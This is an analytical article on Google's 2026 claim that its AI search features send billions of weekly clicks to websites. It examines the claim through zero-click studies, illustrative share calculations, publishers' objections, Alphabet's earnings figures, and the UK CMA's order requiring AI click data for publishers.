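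Another panel gives a similar figure. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses the measurement company Comscore's records of US households' desktop browsing between October 2024 and July 2025. In those records, 31.1% of Google queries led to a visit to an outside website and 68.9% did not. The close match with SparkToro's figure is partly luck, because the paper covers an earlier period and excludes visits to Google's own services, which SparkToro counts as clicks. By SparkToro's definition, the Comscore panel would probably have shown fewer zero-click searches.

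SparkToro's study covers only the United States and probably misses searches in Google's app. The increase since 2024 also combines any effect of AI Overviews with the effects of everything else that changed, including what people use Google for now that many of them also use chatbots. And a zero-click share doesn't measure the number of clicks, because a search with several clicks counts the same as a search with one. In the Agarwal and Sen experiment, searches that led to any click led to about 1.4 on average.

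### From a sample to a worldwide total

To estimate how many clicks AI features send to websites, an outsider would need two numbers:

clicks from AI features = searches that show an AI feature × clicks on its links per search

The studies give only rough values for the second number, the click rate. The experiment implies a little under three clicks on overview links per 100 searches with an overview, while Pew found one per 100 visits. Both studies are from the United States, and neither shows how often people click when they choose to use AI Mode. Because the total covers billions of people, a small difference in the click rate changes it substantially.

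Only Google knows the first number, and outside estimates differ even on the share of searches that show an AI Overview. In early 2026, SparkToro found them on just over 20% of US searches, while Agarwal and Sen found them on about 41%. Liu puts the share at about 40% by mid-2026.

The percentage drops also can't confirm or refute Google's claim, because a 40% drop in clicks per search is compatible with any total number of clicks. If Google showed overviews on twice as many searches and people kept clicking at the same rates, clicks on links in overviews would double, and so would the clicks that websites lose to overviews.

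## The statement of July 17, 2026, and what its numbers can mean

Fox first posted the statement on LinkedIn, on a Friday, in answer to predictions that chatbots would make search engines obsolete and that AI in Search would mean people "never click through to websites anymore". PinMeTo's *Google says AI Search sends billions of clicks weekly* (2026), a post on the software company's blog, reports that Fox answered the first prediction by saying that people use Google Search more than ever now that they can ask whatever is on their minds.

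He answered the second prediction with two figures. He said Google continues to send "billions of clicks to the web every day", much as the company had said in March 2021, and that "AI features in Search alone" now send "billions of clicks to websites every week". He added that Google had only just begun, according to Pixel Envy's blog post *Google Says It Still Sends ‘Billions of Clicks’ to Websites*.

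Most of the outside research has found that people click less often, not that they never click, and a large count of clicks can't show whether that is true. But some publishers talk as if the clicks will stop completely. Conger reports in *Google is building an AI fence around the internet it once championed*, an article for The New York Times, that Nilay Patel of The Verge calls the moment when Google's traffic falls to nothing "Google Zero" and says it has already arrived for publishers. If Fox's figure is right, Google's traffic to the web as a whole has not fallen to nothing.

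Fox posted a shorter version on X at 9:46 PM the same day, and it had 22,000 views when PPC Land captured it. He repeated the weekly figure and wrote that Google had been making the links in its AI features easier to click. He said one of his "personal gripes" was not being able to find a link for something he wanted to explore further. He mentioned two recent additions that let people connect their subscriptions and choose preferred sources, and he promised more. He did not say how many clicks either one brings.

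Liz Reid shared the post and wrote that technology designed around how people think and talk "expands curiosity rather than limits it", and that the AI features were helping people connect with publishers they love, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: We Send Billions Of Clicks To Websites Weekly Through AI Search* (2026). Reid runs the results page and its AI features and works under Fox, so her support confirms that Google's search leadership stands behind the claim, but it adds no evidence that the claim is true.

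*Explaining Nick Fox* (Rijo, 2026) observes that what Fox says about clicks usually becomes Google's position. That happened quickly here, when a Google spokesperson gave Conger the same weekly figure and added that the AI features were "driving significant traffic to websites". Pixel Envy suggests that Google raised the subject only because the Times had asked for comment. Google used the figure again in December, when it released click data to site owners.

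### What was new, and what Fox did not claim

The statement gave a click figure for AI features alone, and Search Engine Journal found no earlier one. *Even If You Hate AI, You Will Use Google AI Search* reports that Reid said in May that Google doesn't share figures on clicks inside AI answers. Two months later Google shared one, but was no more specific than "billions".

By saying "now," Fox suggests that the number of these clicks has grown. It almost certainly has, because Google has been showing AI answers to more people and putting more links in them. But clicks on those links can grow while clicks on organic results shrink.

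Schwartz pointed out on Search Engine Roundtable that Fox did not say websites get more clicks than before. Google had once claimed growth every year, and Reid had claimed a stable total, but Fox said only that Google continues to send billions, which would still be true after a large fall. The omission doesn't prove that clicks fell, because no one would expect a full comparison with earlier years in a short social media post.

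He did claim that people are using Search more. Rijo quotes him as saying that the number of queries is the metric he looks at most. Outside studies of click rates suggest that more queries don't necessarily bring more clicks.

### What share of Google's clicks comes from AI features

Dividing the weekly figure by seven times the daily one gives the share of Google's clicks that comes from AI features. If W is the number of clicks a week from AI features and D is the number of clicks a day from all of Search, then:

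AI share = W ÷ 7D

Fox gave neither number, so the following is only an illustration. It assumes that "billions" means between 2 and 9 billion in both places.

| | D = 2 billion a day | D = 5 billion a day | D = 9 billion a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| W = 2 billion a week | 14% | 6% | 3% |
| W = 5 billion a week | 36% | 14% | 8% |
| W = 9 billion a week | 64% | 26% | 14% |

Fox's words fit both a 3% share, which would make AI features a minor source of visits, and a 64% share, which would make them the main way Google sends people to websites. If the two numbers are equal, the share is one seventh, or about 14%, whatever the number is.

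The true range could be wider, because 12 billion is also "billions". But the weekly number is probably below 14 billion. At that level, AI features would send 2 billion clicks a day, so Google could have said "billions every day" about them too, and companies tend to choose the more impressive unit.

The formula also assumes that the daily total includes clicks from AI features, as the phrase "through Search" suggests. If the total excludes them, the share is W ÷ (7D + W), and the top of the range falls from 64% to 39%.

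Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives some idea of what the true share may be. About 41% of searches in it triggered an AI Overview, and the overview's links got a little under three clicks per 100 of those searches. Across all searches, that is slightly more than one click per 100, out of a total of about 52 clicks to outside websites. Overview links therefore accounted for about 2% of the clicks, below the lowest figure in the table. At that share, Google would have to send about 14 billion clicks a day from all of Search for overviews alone to supply 2 billion a week.

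The experiment doesn't refute Fox, because it covered Americans on desktop computers and ended before Google added more links in May, and the 2% leaves out AI Mode. AI Mode could make a big difference, since every click there comes from an AI feature. People the researchers sent to AI Mode made 0.36 clicks to outside websites per search, more than ten times the rate for links in an overview. If that rate held generally, AI Mode would produce more clicks than all the overview links even if it handled only one search in twenty. Still, the experiment makes the upper half of the range look unlikely for the period it covered.

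### Clicks per person

Google reports about 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, so 2 to 9 billion clicks a week would average 0.8 to 3.6 per user. Both ends of that range are plausible.

The calculation is rough because it divides weekly clicks by monthly users. Fewer people probably use the feature in any one week than in a month, so the average per weekly user is probably higher. Converting the clicks to a monthly total gives about 3.5 to 16 clicks per user per month, but Fox's figure also includes AI Mode, whose billion users overlap with the 2.5 billion to an unknown extent. If there were no overlap, the range would be 2.5 to 11.

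People in the experiment's control group made about 49 searches a week. At slightly more than one click on an overview link per 100 searches, that is roughly half a click per person per week. This is lower than 0.8, but not by enough to make Fox's claim look absurd, particularly since the estimate leaves out AI Mode.

AI Mode alone is unlikely to produce billions of clicks a week. Conger cites a study by the newsletter Growth Memo in which people did not leave AI Mode for the web in about 75% of sessions. If each of the remaining sessions brought one click, AI Mode's billion monthly users would need to average eight sessions a week to produce 2 billion clicks. Google's spokesperson called the study flawed because the sample was small and the participants were given tasks to complete. If the click rate were higher, fewer sessions would be needed.

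### Gross clicks and net effect

Even an exact count from Google wouldn't show the net effect of AI features on clicks to websites, which is what publishers most want to know. Fox's figure is the gross number of clicks on links in those features. The net effect is that number minus the clicks sites would have received if the features didn't exist.

Here is an invented example with two websites. Each would get 10,000 clicks a week from a version of Google without AI features.

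| Clicks per week | Recipe site | Sewing machine repair site |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without AI features | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| With AI features: organic results | 7,000 | 9,000 |
| With AI features: links in AI answers | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| With AI features: total | 9,000 | 11,000 |
| Net effect | −1,000 | +1,000 |

The recipe site loses 3,000 clicks from people who only wanted an oven temperature and found it in the AI answer. It gains 2,000 from links in AI answers, for a net loss of 1,000. The repair site loses 1,000 clicks in the same way. But people also ask Google long questions about jammed bobbins that they would never have typed into an ordinary search box, and the AI answers link to the site's obscure pages, which brings it more clicks than it lost.

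Google could truthfully say that its AI features sent these two sites 4,000 clicks, and the recipe site's owner could truthfully say that AI had reduced the site's traffic from Google by a tenth. The net effect for the two sites together is zero.

Some sites have probably lost traffic while others haven't. According to PPC Land, the advertising exchange Index Exchange found that 69% of its publishers had fewer opportunities to show ads in 2025 than the year before, with an average decline of 14%. The other 31% didn't report a decline. These figures reflect all of a publisher's traffic, though, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of Google's AI. The same applies to Wikipedia's 8% drop in human visitors over a year, which Conger reported. Wikipedia could be getting many clicks from AI answers and still be losing readers.

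AI Mode can also raise the gross figure while lowering the net one. If a person switched from ordinary Search to AI Mode and clicked at the rates found in the experiment, 100 searches would add about 36 clicks to the count for AI features, but websites would lose 17 visits. The researchers treat the AI Mode rate as exploratory, so the exact numbers matter less than the direction of the changes.

For AI Overviews, the experiment found that organic results lost roughly ten clicks for every click on an overview link. If that ratio held worldwide, which nobody has shown, 2 billion weekly clicks on overview links would come with a loss of about 20 billion clicks on organic results. On that assumption, a higher count of overview clicks would indicate a larger net loss of clicks for websites.

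Measuring the net effect requires a way to see what would happen without the AI features. The experiment hid them from some users. A site can also remove itself from them, as one did in a test described by Southern (2026) in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*. The test also found a possible rise in clicks on the site's regular listings. If the rise was real, some of that 21% had replaced other clicks instead of adding to them. Even a detailed count of clicks can't show this on its own. Wilson-Beales (2026) says in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found* that the reports Google released in December likewise can't show how much traffic AI has displaced.

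### Which clicks Google may have counted

Fox didn't define "AI features in Search". Schwartz took it to mean AI Overviews and AI Mode, which is the natural reading, but Google also uses the term for similar functions. The words "in Search" presumably exclude the separate Gemini app. They may also exclude Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, which has its own AI features. Wilson-Beales notes that Google now reports those features separately from the ones in Search.

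The total also depends on which links count. "Through AI features" suggests links inside the AI answer, but Mueller's 2025 claim about click quality covered the whole results page. In the experiment, counting clicks from the whole page would have produced about 14 times as many as counting only those from the AI answer. If Fox was counting the whole page, "billions" would be much less impressive.

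*Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web* (Southern, 2026) describes several types of link in AI Overviews, with different destinations. Some AI answers also contain advertisements. According to Rijo, Fox said in April that these keep the same labels and separation from organic content as in ordinary search. Clicks on advertisements also take people to websites, but the websites pay for them. Fox didn't say whether his figure includes these clicks.

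Fox also did not say whether the total includes clicks to Google's own sites. SparkToro counts visits to Maps and YouTube, Tech Newsday reported, while Search Console leaves out clicks that stay on Google's platform. Fox wrote of clicks "to websites", which could include YouTube. If it does, people who go from an AI answer to a YouTube video add to the total without visiting any outside publisher.

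The period is just as vague. "Every week" could mean that the number never falls below 2 billion, or that it averages more than that over some months. Without a starting date, readers can't tell how fast the number has grown. Fox didn't name any countries, so the figure is presumably worldwide.

### "Without a denominator"

Several people replying to Fox on X objected that he gave a count with nothing to compare it to. One called billions of clicks "a vanity metric without a denominator" and accused Fox of wanting congratulations for returning a fraction of the traffic that AI answers absorb, PPC Land reported.

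A denominator would help, but different denominators measure different things. Dividing the clicks by impressions would give a click-through rate. Dividing by the number of searches with an AI feature would show how often an AI answer leads anyone to a website. Dividing by all clicks from Search would give the AI share, and Fox did supply that denominator, though "billions" a day is too vague to be of much use. None of these ratios would show the net effect of AI features on clicks to websites. The complaint that Google returns only a fraction of what it takes is about that net effect, so testing the complaint would require a comparison with a Google that has no AI features.

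Pixel Envy dismissed the daily figure as another way of saying that Google has a monopoly on web searches. This is partly right, because a company with billions of users can send billions of clicks even if each person clicks rarely. The size of the number therefore mostly reflects the size of the audience. The weekly figure is a little more informative because it rules out the possibility that almost nobody clicks the links in AI answers.

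Another reply asked what plan Google had for sharing revenue with the websites whose information goes into the answers. An exact count from Fox would not have settled that question, since a site can supply material for an answer and get no clicks. A third person, posting as Fabien SEO, warned that a number of websites would gradually disappear if nothing changed. PPC Land found no response from Google among the replies.

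## Search Engine Journal's objection that the figure could not be checked

Most of the people who replied to Fox on X were angry about what AI answers take from websites. The next day, July 18, Matt G. Southern, senior news writer at Search Engine Journal, raised a narrower objection, that nobody outside Google could check whether AI features send billions of clicks a week. He didn't dispute the claim itself.

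### The argument of July 18

Taken together, Southern's points mean that outsiders cannot check Google's figure by recalculating it from published data, comparing it with earlier figures, or looking up their own share of it.

Google had published neither the data behind the weekly figure nor the method, so nobody could recalculate it. Southern also found no earlier click count for AI features alone, so readers couldn't tell how much the number had grown. He noted that Fox introduced the daily figure with "as we've shared before" but didn't say this about the weekly one.

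The remaining way to check the figure was Search Console, but its generative AI report still showed impressions without clicks, and only to a limited group of site owners. Search Engine Journal concluded that Google had the click figure while websites had impressions. The report's data went back only to May 18, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026).

Site owners couldn't work out the missing number by subtraction, because the ordinary Search Console report still gave them only the combined total. Suppose a gardening site gets 20,000 clicks from Google in a week, and its links appear 100,000 times in AI features. At a click-through rate of 0.5%, those links would bring in 500 clicks, or 2.5% of the site's Google traffic, while at 5% they would bring in 5,000, or 25%. The owner would see the same numbers in Search Console in both cases.

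Knowing the true number wouldn't have let this owner verify Fox's total, because 5,000 clicks is only 0.00025% of 2 billion. Verifying the total would require pooling data from a great many sites and estimating how much of the web they represent. Southern's article also complains that a total for every website doesn't show how any particular site is doing, so even an audited count would not have told the owner whether AI features were worth appearing in. This complaint is easier to satisfy, because it only requires click counts for the owner's own site.

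### Exact revenue, round traffic figures

On July 22, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported its second-quarter results. Southern returned to the subject three days later in Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q2* (2026), which contrasts Alphabet's precise revenue figures with Google's vague statements about traffic. Revenue from "Google Search & other" was $63.27 billion, 17% more than a year earlier. Growth had risen from 10% in the first quarter of 2025 to 12%, 15%, 17% and then 19% in the first quarter of 2026, so the latest figure was the first slowdown in more than a year. Readers can see that slowdown because Alphabet reports revenue every quarter, but they could not detect a similar change in traffic from the phrase "billions of clicks."

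Readers can also check some of the numbers in Alphabet's filing (2026) against each other. It gives revenue for the second quarter and the first half of both years. Subtracting the second-quarter figures from the first-half figures gives first-quarter revenue of $60.4 billion in 2026 and $50.7 billion in 2025, an increase of 19%. That matches the growth rate announced in April in *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026).

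Alphabet does report changes in "paid clicks", which it defines as clicks on advertisements on Google's search pages and on its other properties, such as Gmail, Maps and Google Play. In the second quarter these rose 13%, while the average price per click rose 3%. Together, these imply revenue growth of about 16% (1.13 × 1.03 = 1.164), close to the reported 17% after allowing for rounding. If one of these figures had been badly wrong, the mismatch might have been visible.

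Here is what Google and Alphabet had made public by late July:

| | Amount | Change in a year | Published definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search & other revenue | $63.27 billion a quarter | +17% | Yes |
| Clicks on advertisements | Not given | +13% | Yes |
| Clicks to the web from Search | "Billions" a day | Not given in July | No |
| Clicks to websites from AI features | "Billions" a week | Not given | No |

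The contrast holds, but the revenue figures also have gaps. "Search & other" includes money from Gmail, Maps and Google Play, and Alphabet doesn't say how much of it comes from AI features. Search Engine Journal noted that Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, named retail and finance among the industries behind the growth without saying how much each contributed. The filing gives paid clicks only as a percentage change, so investors don't get a count either.

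A percentage change would still be much better than what website owners have now. If Google published the percentage change in organic clicks every quarter, using a fixed definition, readers could check Reid's claim that total volume was "relatively stable" without Google disclosing the total.

Southern was wrong to write that Google's broader claims about traffic came from blog posts, interviews and social media, not from its earnings reports. In *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), the chief executive told investors that Google was "now sending billions of clicks to websites every week through AI features in Search". The weekly figure had appeared on LinkedIn five days earlier, and Pichai did not make it any more exact.

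### Claims about usage, volume and quality

Search Engine Journal sorted Google's public statements about traffic into claims about how much people use Search, how many clicks it sends and how good those clicks are. Southern objected that all of them lacked precise counts, stable definitions, separate figures for ordinary results and each AI feature, and click data for individual sites, though the three kinds of claim need different evidence.

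The usage claims tend to be about records. Pichai said in April that queries were at an all-time high, and both he and Fox said that Search usage set a record during the 2026 World Cup. Outsiders would need the number of searches in each period to test such a claim, counted in the same way and with a rule for follow-up questions in AI Mode. Even then, they would learn little about traffic to websites, because many people who search during a football match want the score, which Google shows on its own page.

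According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Pichai said with Alphabet's next results that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, again without giving a count. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that growth in paid clicks slowed to 8% that quarter, from 13% in the quarter before. Paid clicks also depend on advertisers' budgets and the number of ads Google shows, so this isn't evidence about organic clicks. But it does show that faster growth in searches doesn't guarantee faster growth in clicks, even on the links that earn Google money.

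Fox's two figures are claims about volume. Testing them requires at least a dated number, a list of the features it covers and a rule for which clicks count. A second number, produced the same way a year later, would show whether clicks from AI features were growing. Matching figures for organic results would show whether total clicks from both were growing, which matters more to publishers.

Claims about click quality are the hardest to test. To check Reid's claim about bounce clicks, an outsider would need to know how many seconds a visit must last not to count as a bounce, and how many clicks fell above and below that cutoff before and after Google introduced AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen had run a similar test on their own participants, but site owners couldn't repeat it because they couldn't tell which of their visitors had come from an AI feature.

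### The three disclosures

Search Engine Journal asked for clicks and click-through rates in the generative AI report, a published method for calculating the totals, and a breakdown by feature.

Clicks and click-through rates would show owners how much traffic their sites get from AI features. They wouldn't settle the argument about quality, because they don't show what visitors did after clicking. To find that out, owners would have to be able to identify those visitors in their own analytics software. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) said in notes published in June that Google should give publishers an easy way to identify such clicks so that they can judge their quality. Southern quoted that passage in June but left the idea out of his list in July.

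If Google published its method, readers would know what the "billions" figure counts, such as whether it includes visits to YouTube or clicks on organic results below an AI Overview. They would still have to trust that Google applied the method correctly.

The breakdown by feature may sound like a detail, but it could change the meaning of the figure more than anything else on the list. Agarwal and Sen's results imply that websites lose about nine clicks, net, for each click on an overview link, but only about half a click for each one in AI Mode. If those ratios held worldwide, 2 billion weekly clicks would have very different implications depending on where they came from:

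| Source of 2 billion weekly clicks | Approximate net loss to websites per week |
|---|---:|
| All from AI Overviews | 18 billion |
| Half from each | 9.5 billion |
| All from AI Mode | 1 billion |

The amounts are only illustrative because the experiment was limited. AI Mode looks better partly because nearly every click in it counts toward the total for AI features, including clicks that would have gone to the same website anyway. Still, the same headline figure could accompany a small loss or a very large one, and readers can't tell which without the breakdown.

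Google met the first request on December 1, but according to Wilson-Beales, the new data combine AI Overviews and AI Mode in a single report, so site owners still can't separate the two.

### What the argument proves

Southern showed that outsiders couldn't verify the figure. That doesn't make it false, and he didn't say it was. Two billion clicks a week is plausible given Google's user numbers, but 1 billion or 4 billion would have looked plausible too.

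The lack of data also limits what Google's critics can show. In July, Schwartz wrote on Search Engine Roundtable that he and his readers were getting less traffic from Google than before the AI features. That is probably true of many of his readers, who run or advise websites. But Schwartz would have needed the same unpublished logs to establish what happened to the total number of clicks Google sends to websites.

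The comparison with revenue is less fair to Google than it first appears, because the revenue figure is more precise partly for legal reasons. US securities law requires Alphabet to report its revenue every quarter. Its top executives must certify the report, and an outside accountant reviews the quarterly figures and audits the annual ones. No similar US law made Google report the clicks it sends to websites.

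Ordinary readers can't inspect Alphabet's accounts any more than Google's click logs, although Search Engine Journal wrote that everyone can verify the revenue numbers. Readers can check that the published numbers fit together, and rely on accountants who have seen the records. Google could offer something similar for clicks by letting an independent auditor examine the logs and publish a conclusion. That would deal with the question of trust without exposing any site's data, though it isn't one of the disclosures Southern requested.

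Legal duty can't fully explain why Google is more exact about some figures than others, because it often volunteers precise numbers. When Pichai repeated the weekly click figure, he also said that the services through which outside developers use Google's AI models were processing about 22 billion tokens, or fragments of text, per minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Investors thus got an approximate count and an earlier figure to compare it with for tokens, but only "billions" a week for clicks. Southern's comparison is strongest here, because Google evidently chooses how exact to be.

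The earnings call makes the weekly figure somewhat more credible. US law prohibits companies from misleading investors about anything important to them, so Alphabet's lawyers had a reason to make sure that Google's logs supported the claim. It would be surprising if the true number were below 2 billion by Google's definition, but this doesn't show what that definition is.

### Why the report left out clicks

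Google had given its reason on June 3, when it announced the generative AI report. It wrote in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that it was "continuing to work with website owners to understand what insights will be most helpful" and would add more metrics over time. It did not name the metrics or give a date. Search Engine Roundtable reported that when Schwartz asked specifically about clicks, a spokesperson sent him the same sentence.

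Schwartz didn't believe it, and after Fox's post in July he wrote on Search Engine Roundtable that Google left out the clicks because it "does not want us to see our click-through rates" from AI features beside those from traditional search. Pixel Envy quoted him and added sarcastically that this must be an oversight Google would be eager to correct.

The stated reason was weak even in June, because it is hard to believe that Google needed more research to learn that website owners wanted to know how many people visited their websites. Journalists had been asking Google for separate click data since 2024. According to Search Engine Journal, the CMA's notes, published the same week as the report, listed clicks and click-through rates among the data publishers should get. Several search consultants immediately complained about the omission, including Joy Hawkins, who wrote that she could "only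 imagine why they wouldn't include clicks".

Google must have been able to count clicks from AI features separately, since Fox gave a weekly figure for them. Preparing the data for millions of site owners may have taken more work, but Google didn't give that as its reason.

This doesn't prove that Schwartz was right about the motive. Google may have worried that site owners would misread click-through rates, given its different rules for counting impressions, or would design their pages around the data, as Pichai had warned in 2024. Publishing clicks without rates wouldn't have avoided either problem, because any owner with both clicks and impressions can calculate the rates.

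Google also had a commercial reason to hold the data back. Search Engine Journal reported that the CMA wanted its order to give publishers more bargaining power when they seek deals with Google over their content. A publisher who knows that AI features bring few visitors has less to lose by withdrawing from them and can ask for more money to stay. If the clicks were plentiful, Google would have had a good reason to show them, so the omission was some evidence that many sites would find the numbers disappointing.

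## The UK order and the click data released in December 2026

When Fox posted his figure in July, Google already had a legal duty to show publishers their clicks from AI features by early December. The CMA, the UK's competition authority, had imposed this duty on June 3, 2026, as part of the Publisher Conduct Requirement. On the same day, Google launched its generative AI report, which did not yet include clicks, and began rolling out a Search Console opt-out that keeps a site's content out of AI features.

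### The legal basis

The CMA made the order under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets it designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set rules for the company's conduct in that activity. It designated Google for general search in October 2025 and published draft rules on AI and publishers in January 2026. The final version is the first such requirement the CMA has imposed on any company, according to its summary for publishers, *The publisher conduct requirement*.

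The stated aim of the CMA's full decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), is to let publishers make "properly informed and meaningful decisions" about how they deal with Google Search. Google must let them withhold their content from its AI, tell them how it uses that content and how people respond to it, and credit them clearly in AI answers. The CMA based the data requirement on its power to make a designated company provide clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information. "Publisher" means anyone who makes content available on the web, so a plumber with a website has the same rights as a newspaper.

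### The duty to provide click data

The order calls for "clear and detailed metrics" on how users engage with a publisher's content in AI features, as the CMA's page *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) puts it. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* list what Google should provide:

- impressions, including data on where an AI feature credits the publisher;
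- clicks from links in AI features to the publisher's website, with an easy way for the publisher to identify them;
- click-through rate.

Google should give each publisher its own figures through a widely accessible platform such as Search Console. It must keep these figures separate from those for ordinary web, image and video results, and from those for every other part of Search except other AI features. Google may therefore combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, and the CMA's summary describes the metrics as "aggregated across features".

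The notes describe click-through rate as the percentage of users who click, while Google divides clicks by impressions. Suppose one person sees a site's link in three successive AI Mode answers and clicks it once. The rate is 100% by the notes' description but 33% by Google's method, which counts one click and three impressions. The CMA probably didn't intend a different measure, since its definition also uses "clicks" and "impressions".

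The duty covers only what Google shows to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based, so a British newspaper isn't entitled to the figures for its American readers. The notes are an interpretation, so Google can take another approach if it shows the CMA that it still complies.

### Why the CMA accepted a combined figure

The most common request about data in the consultation was for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA lists 16 respondents who asked for them, including the BBC, the Financial Times and Skyscanner. A few argued that people use the two features differently, or that the features send different amounts of traffic.

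Google replied that AI Overviews and AI Mode increasingly work as one feature, because a user can move from the first to the second without losing the context of the question. It also said that figures for each feature would be too volatile to compare over time. The CMA withheld the cause of this volatility from the published decision.

Google's first argument has some merit. If someone reads an AI Overview, asks a follow-up question and then clicks a link in AI Mode, a count for AI Mode alone doesn't show the overview's role. But the person still clicked in one identifiable place. If the figures are volatile, publishers could average them over several months themselves.

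The CMA decided it had not seen "a convincing case" for more detailed metrics. The combined figure suits the decision publishers face, because the opt-out makes them accept or refuse the AI features together. It is much less useful for interpreting Fox's claim, because Agarwal and Sen's experiment implies that a click from an AI Overview comes with a far larger loss of other clicks than a click from AI Mode.

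Guardian Media Group and the European Publishers Council also wanted metrics that would show how AI features affect traffic compared with traditional search. These metrics would have come close to measuring the net effect. The CMA did not change the data it expected from Google.

The CMA also told Google to give publishers referral information showing whether a visit came from an AI feature or from another part of Search, so that they could judge the quality of their clicks. Google had argued that most publishers could already do this by combining Search Console with their own analytics software, but the CMA disagreed. With the referral information, a newspaper could count how many visitors from AI features took out a subscription. The CMA preferred this to a quality score from Google because publishers would trust their own assessments more. A publisher could also test Reid's claims about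 quality clicks on its own site, using its own definition of quality.

### The deadline and the CMA's access to data

Most of the order was due to take effect six months after publication, and the CMA gives the date as December 3, 2026. Google has three more months to let publishers opt out page by page, which it said would take extra engineering work.

Several publishers and trade groups wanted an independent audit at the start, but the CMA decided not to require one. Google must instead file a compliance report every six months for the first year, then annually if the CMA is generally satisfied. The CMA expects Google to publish a summary or a non-confidential version. The CMA can also demand information from Google or commission a report from an outside expert.

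These powers could give the CMA access to click data that no researcher or journalist can get. It plans to look at impressions, clicks and referrals when it judges whether the order helps publishers keep their traffic. But its focus is the UK, and Google must give each publisher only that publisher's own numbers, not publish a total for all websites.

### Six months of impressions without clicks

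Practical Ecommerce's *Search Console's New AI Data Is a Start* criticized the June report for neither defining impressions nor letting site owners filter them by feature. The report also left out Search Labs, where people try experimental features, according to *Search Console's New Generative AI Report*, a page by Quattr, which sells search software.

MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* (2026) reported that a site that opts out gets no impressions or traffic from AI features but stays visible in traditional search. Google says it doesn't use the choice as a ranking signal. The order also bars Google from demoting a site in the ordinary results, or removing the text snippet under its link, because the owner opted out. The CMA accepts that Google may be unable to prevent every indirect effect on its rankings.

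On July 21, four days after Fox's post, *Google's AI Search Data Is Growing, But The Gaps Remain* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google was adding AI search data to Search Console and to Merchant Center, its tool for retailers. The data still did not include clicks or individual queries. By August 31, Google had extended the impression reports to all sites worldwide, according to *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (Southern, 2026). Google made the opt-out available globally the same day.

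Site owners everywhere could now opt out of the AI features, but they couldn't see how many visits they would risk losing. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, whose company Candr Media owns the review site Trusted Reviews. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes the remark from a Digiday report. Josh Muncke of The Economist Group said his team hadn't tested the control either and wanted to make "more structured, data-driven calls". Carly Steven of the Daily Mail said publishers still need to appear where their users are, which is a reason to stay in that doesn't depend on clicks.

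The decision was harder because publishers had to opt out of all the features or none. Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body, objected to this. Wilson-Beales mentions a report that sites which opt out could also lose their place in the Top Stories block when Google places it inside an AI Overview. Google hasn't confirmed this.

Abu-Fadel reported that David Buttle, who founded a coalition on AI standards for publishers, suspects Google wants to send publishers just enough traffic that they stay in voluntarily, so that it doesn't have to offer them something else in return. That would explain why Google was making links more prominent, but so would Google's stated reason, that people want to find websites. The order allows Google to promote the benefits of staying in and negotiate deals with publishers over their use of the opt-out.

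Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* that on November 2, a month before the deadline, Google said it had nothing to announce about more AI search data. Google also hadn't confirmed whether publishers outside the UK would get the click data. On November 29, Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console To Add Click Data For Generative AI Features Report*, cited an anonymous source who expected the data within weeks. Schwartz guessed that Google would start with a few site owners under a confidentiality agreement.

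### The release of December 1

Two days later, and two days before the deadline, Google began releasing the click data to sites worldwide, which it announced in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026). Dicker had expected the data shortly before Black Friday, when publishers might not want to risk changing how they appear on Google, but it arrived four days after Black Friday.

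Google's updated help page, which Schwartz quotes, defines a click as one that takes a user "to your site from a generative AI feature in Google Search". Impressions and click-through rate have their usual meanings but cover only links in those features. The site-level data therefore excludes clicks on organic results below an AI Overview, because those links aren't in the AI feature. Fox's statement left open whether such clicks counted, and Google hasn't said whether it used the help page's definition for its weekly total.

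Google also announced query groups, which sort searches into topics. The owner of a sewing machine repair site might see one group about jammed bobbins instead of hundreds of differently worded questions. Google said it couldn't show the individual queries for privacy reasons, because so many of them are unique. A long question that only one person has typed could reveal something about that person, but this doesn't apply to short queries that thousands of people use.

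The third addition, AI impression share, presumably tells owners what part of their impressions comes from AI features. Impressions measure how often people see links, so this figure doesn't help count clicks. *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that query groups and impression share were not yet available when the click data appeared.

The UK order required Google to act by December 3, but didn't require it to release figures for users in other countries. The CMA had pointed out that complying more broadly could spare Google the cost of treating the UK differently. Google said it wanted to help websites "optimize for all the ways people are searching", and Schwartz quotes no other reason from the announcement.

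In the same announcement, Google repeated that its AI features were "sending billions of clicks to the web every week". Four and a half months after Fox's post, Google still gave no count, so readers couldn't tell whether the number had changed. Schwartz wrote that he chuckles when he reads such statements. Google also compared click-through rates, but the comparison shows how sites fare relative to their own averages, not the total number of clicks.

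### Which links in an AI Overview lead to websites

Not every link in an AI Overview takes the reader to a website, and Search Console counts clicks only on links to external pages, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Link Placement Makes Search Console Tracking Tricky* (2025). The main types work as follows:

| Link in an AI Overview | Where it leads | Does Search Console count a click? |
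|---|---|---|
| Link within or beside the text | A website | Yes |
| Source card beside or below the answer | A website | Yes |
| Suggestion for further reading | Usually a website | Yes, if the page is external |
| Icon that changes the source cards | Nowhere, the reader stays on the page | No |
| Linked term that starts another search | Google's own results | No |
| Top Stories headline | A website | Yes, but perhaps not in the generative AI report |

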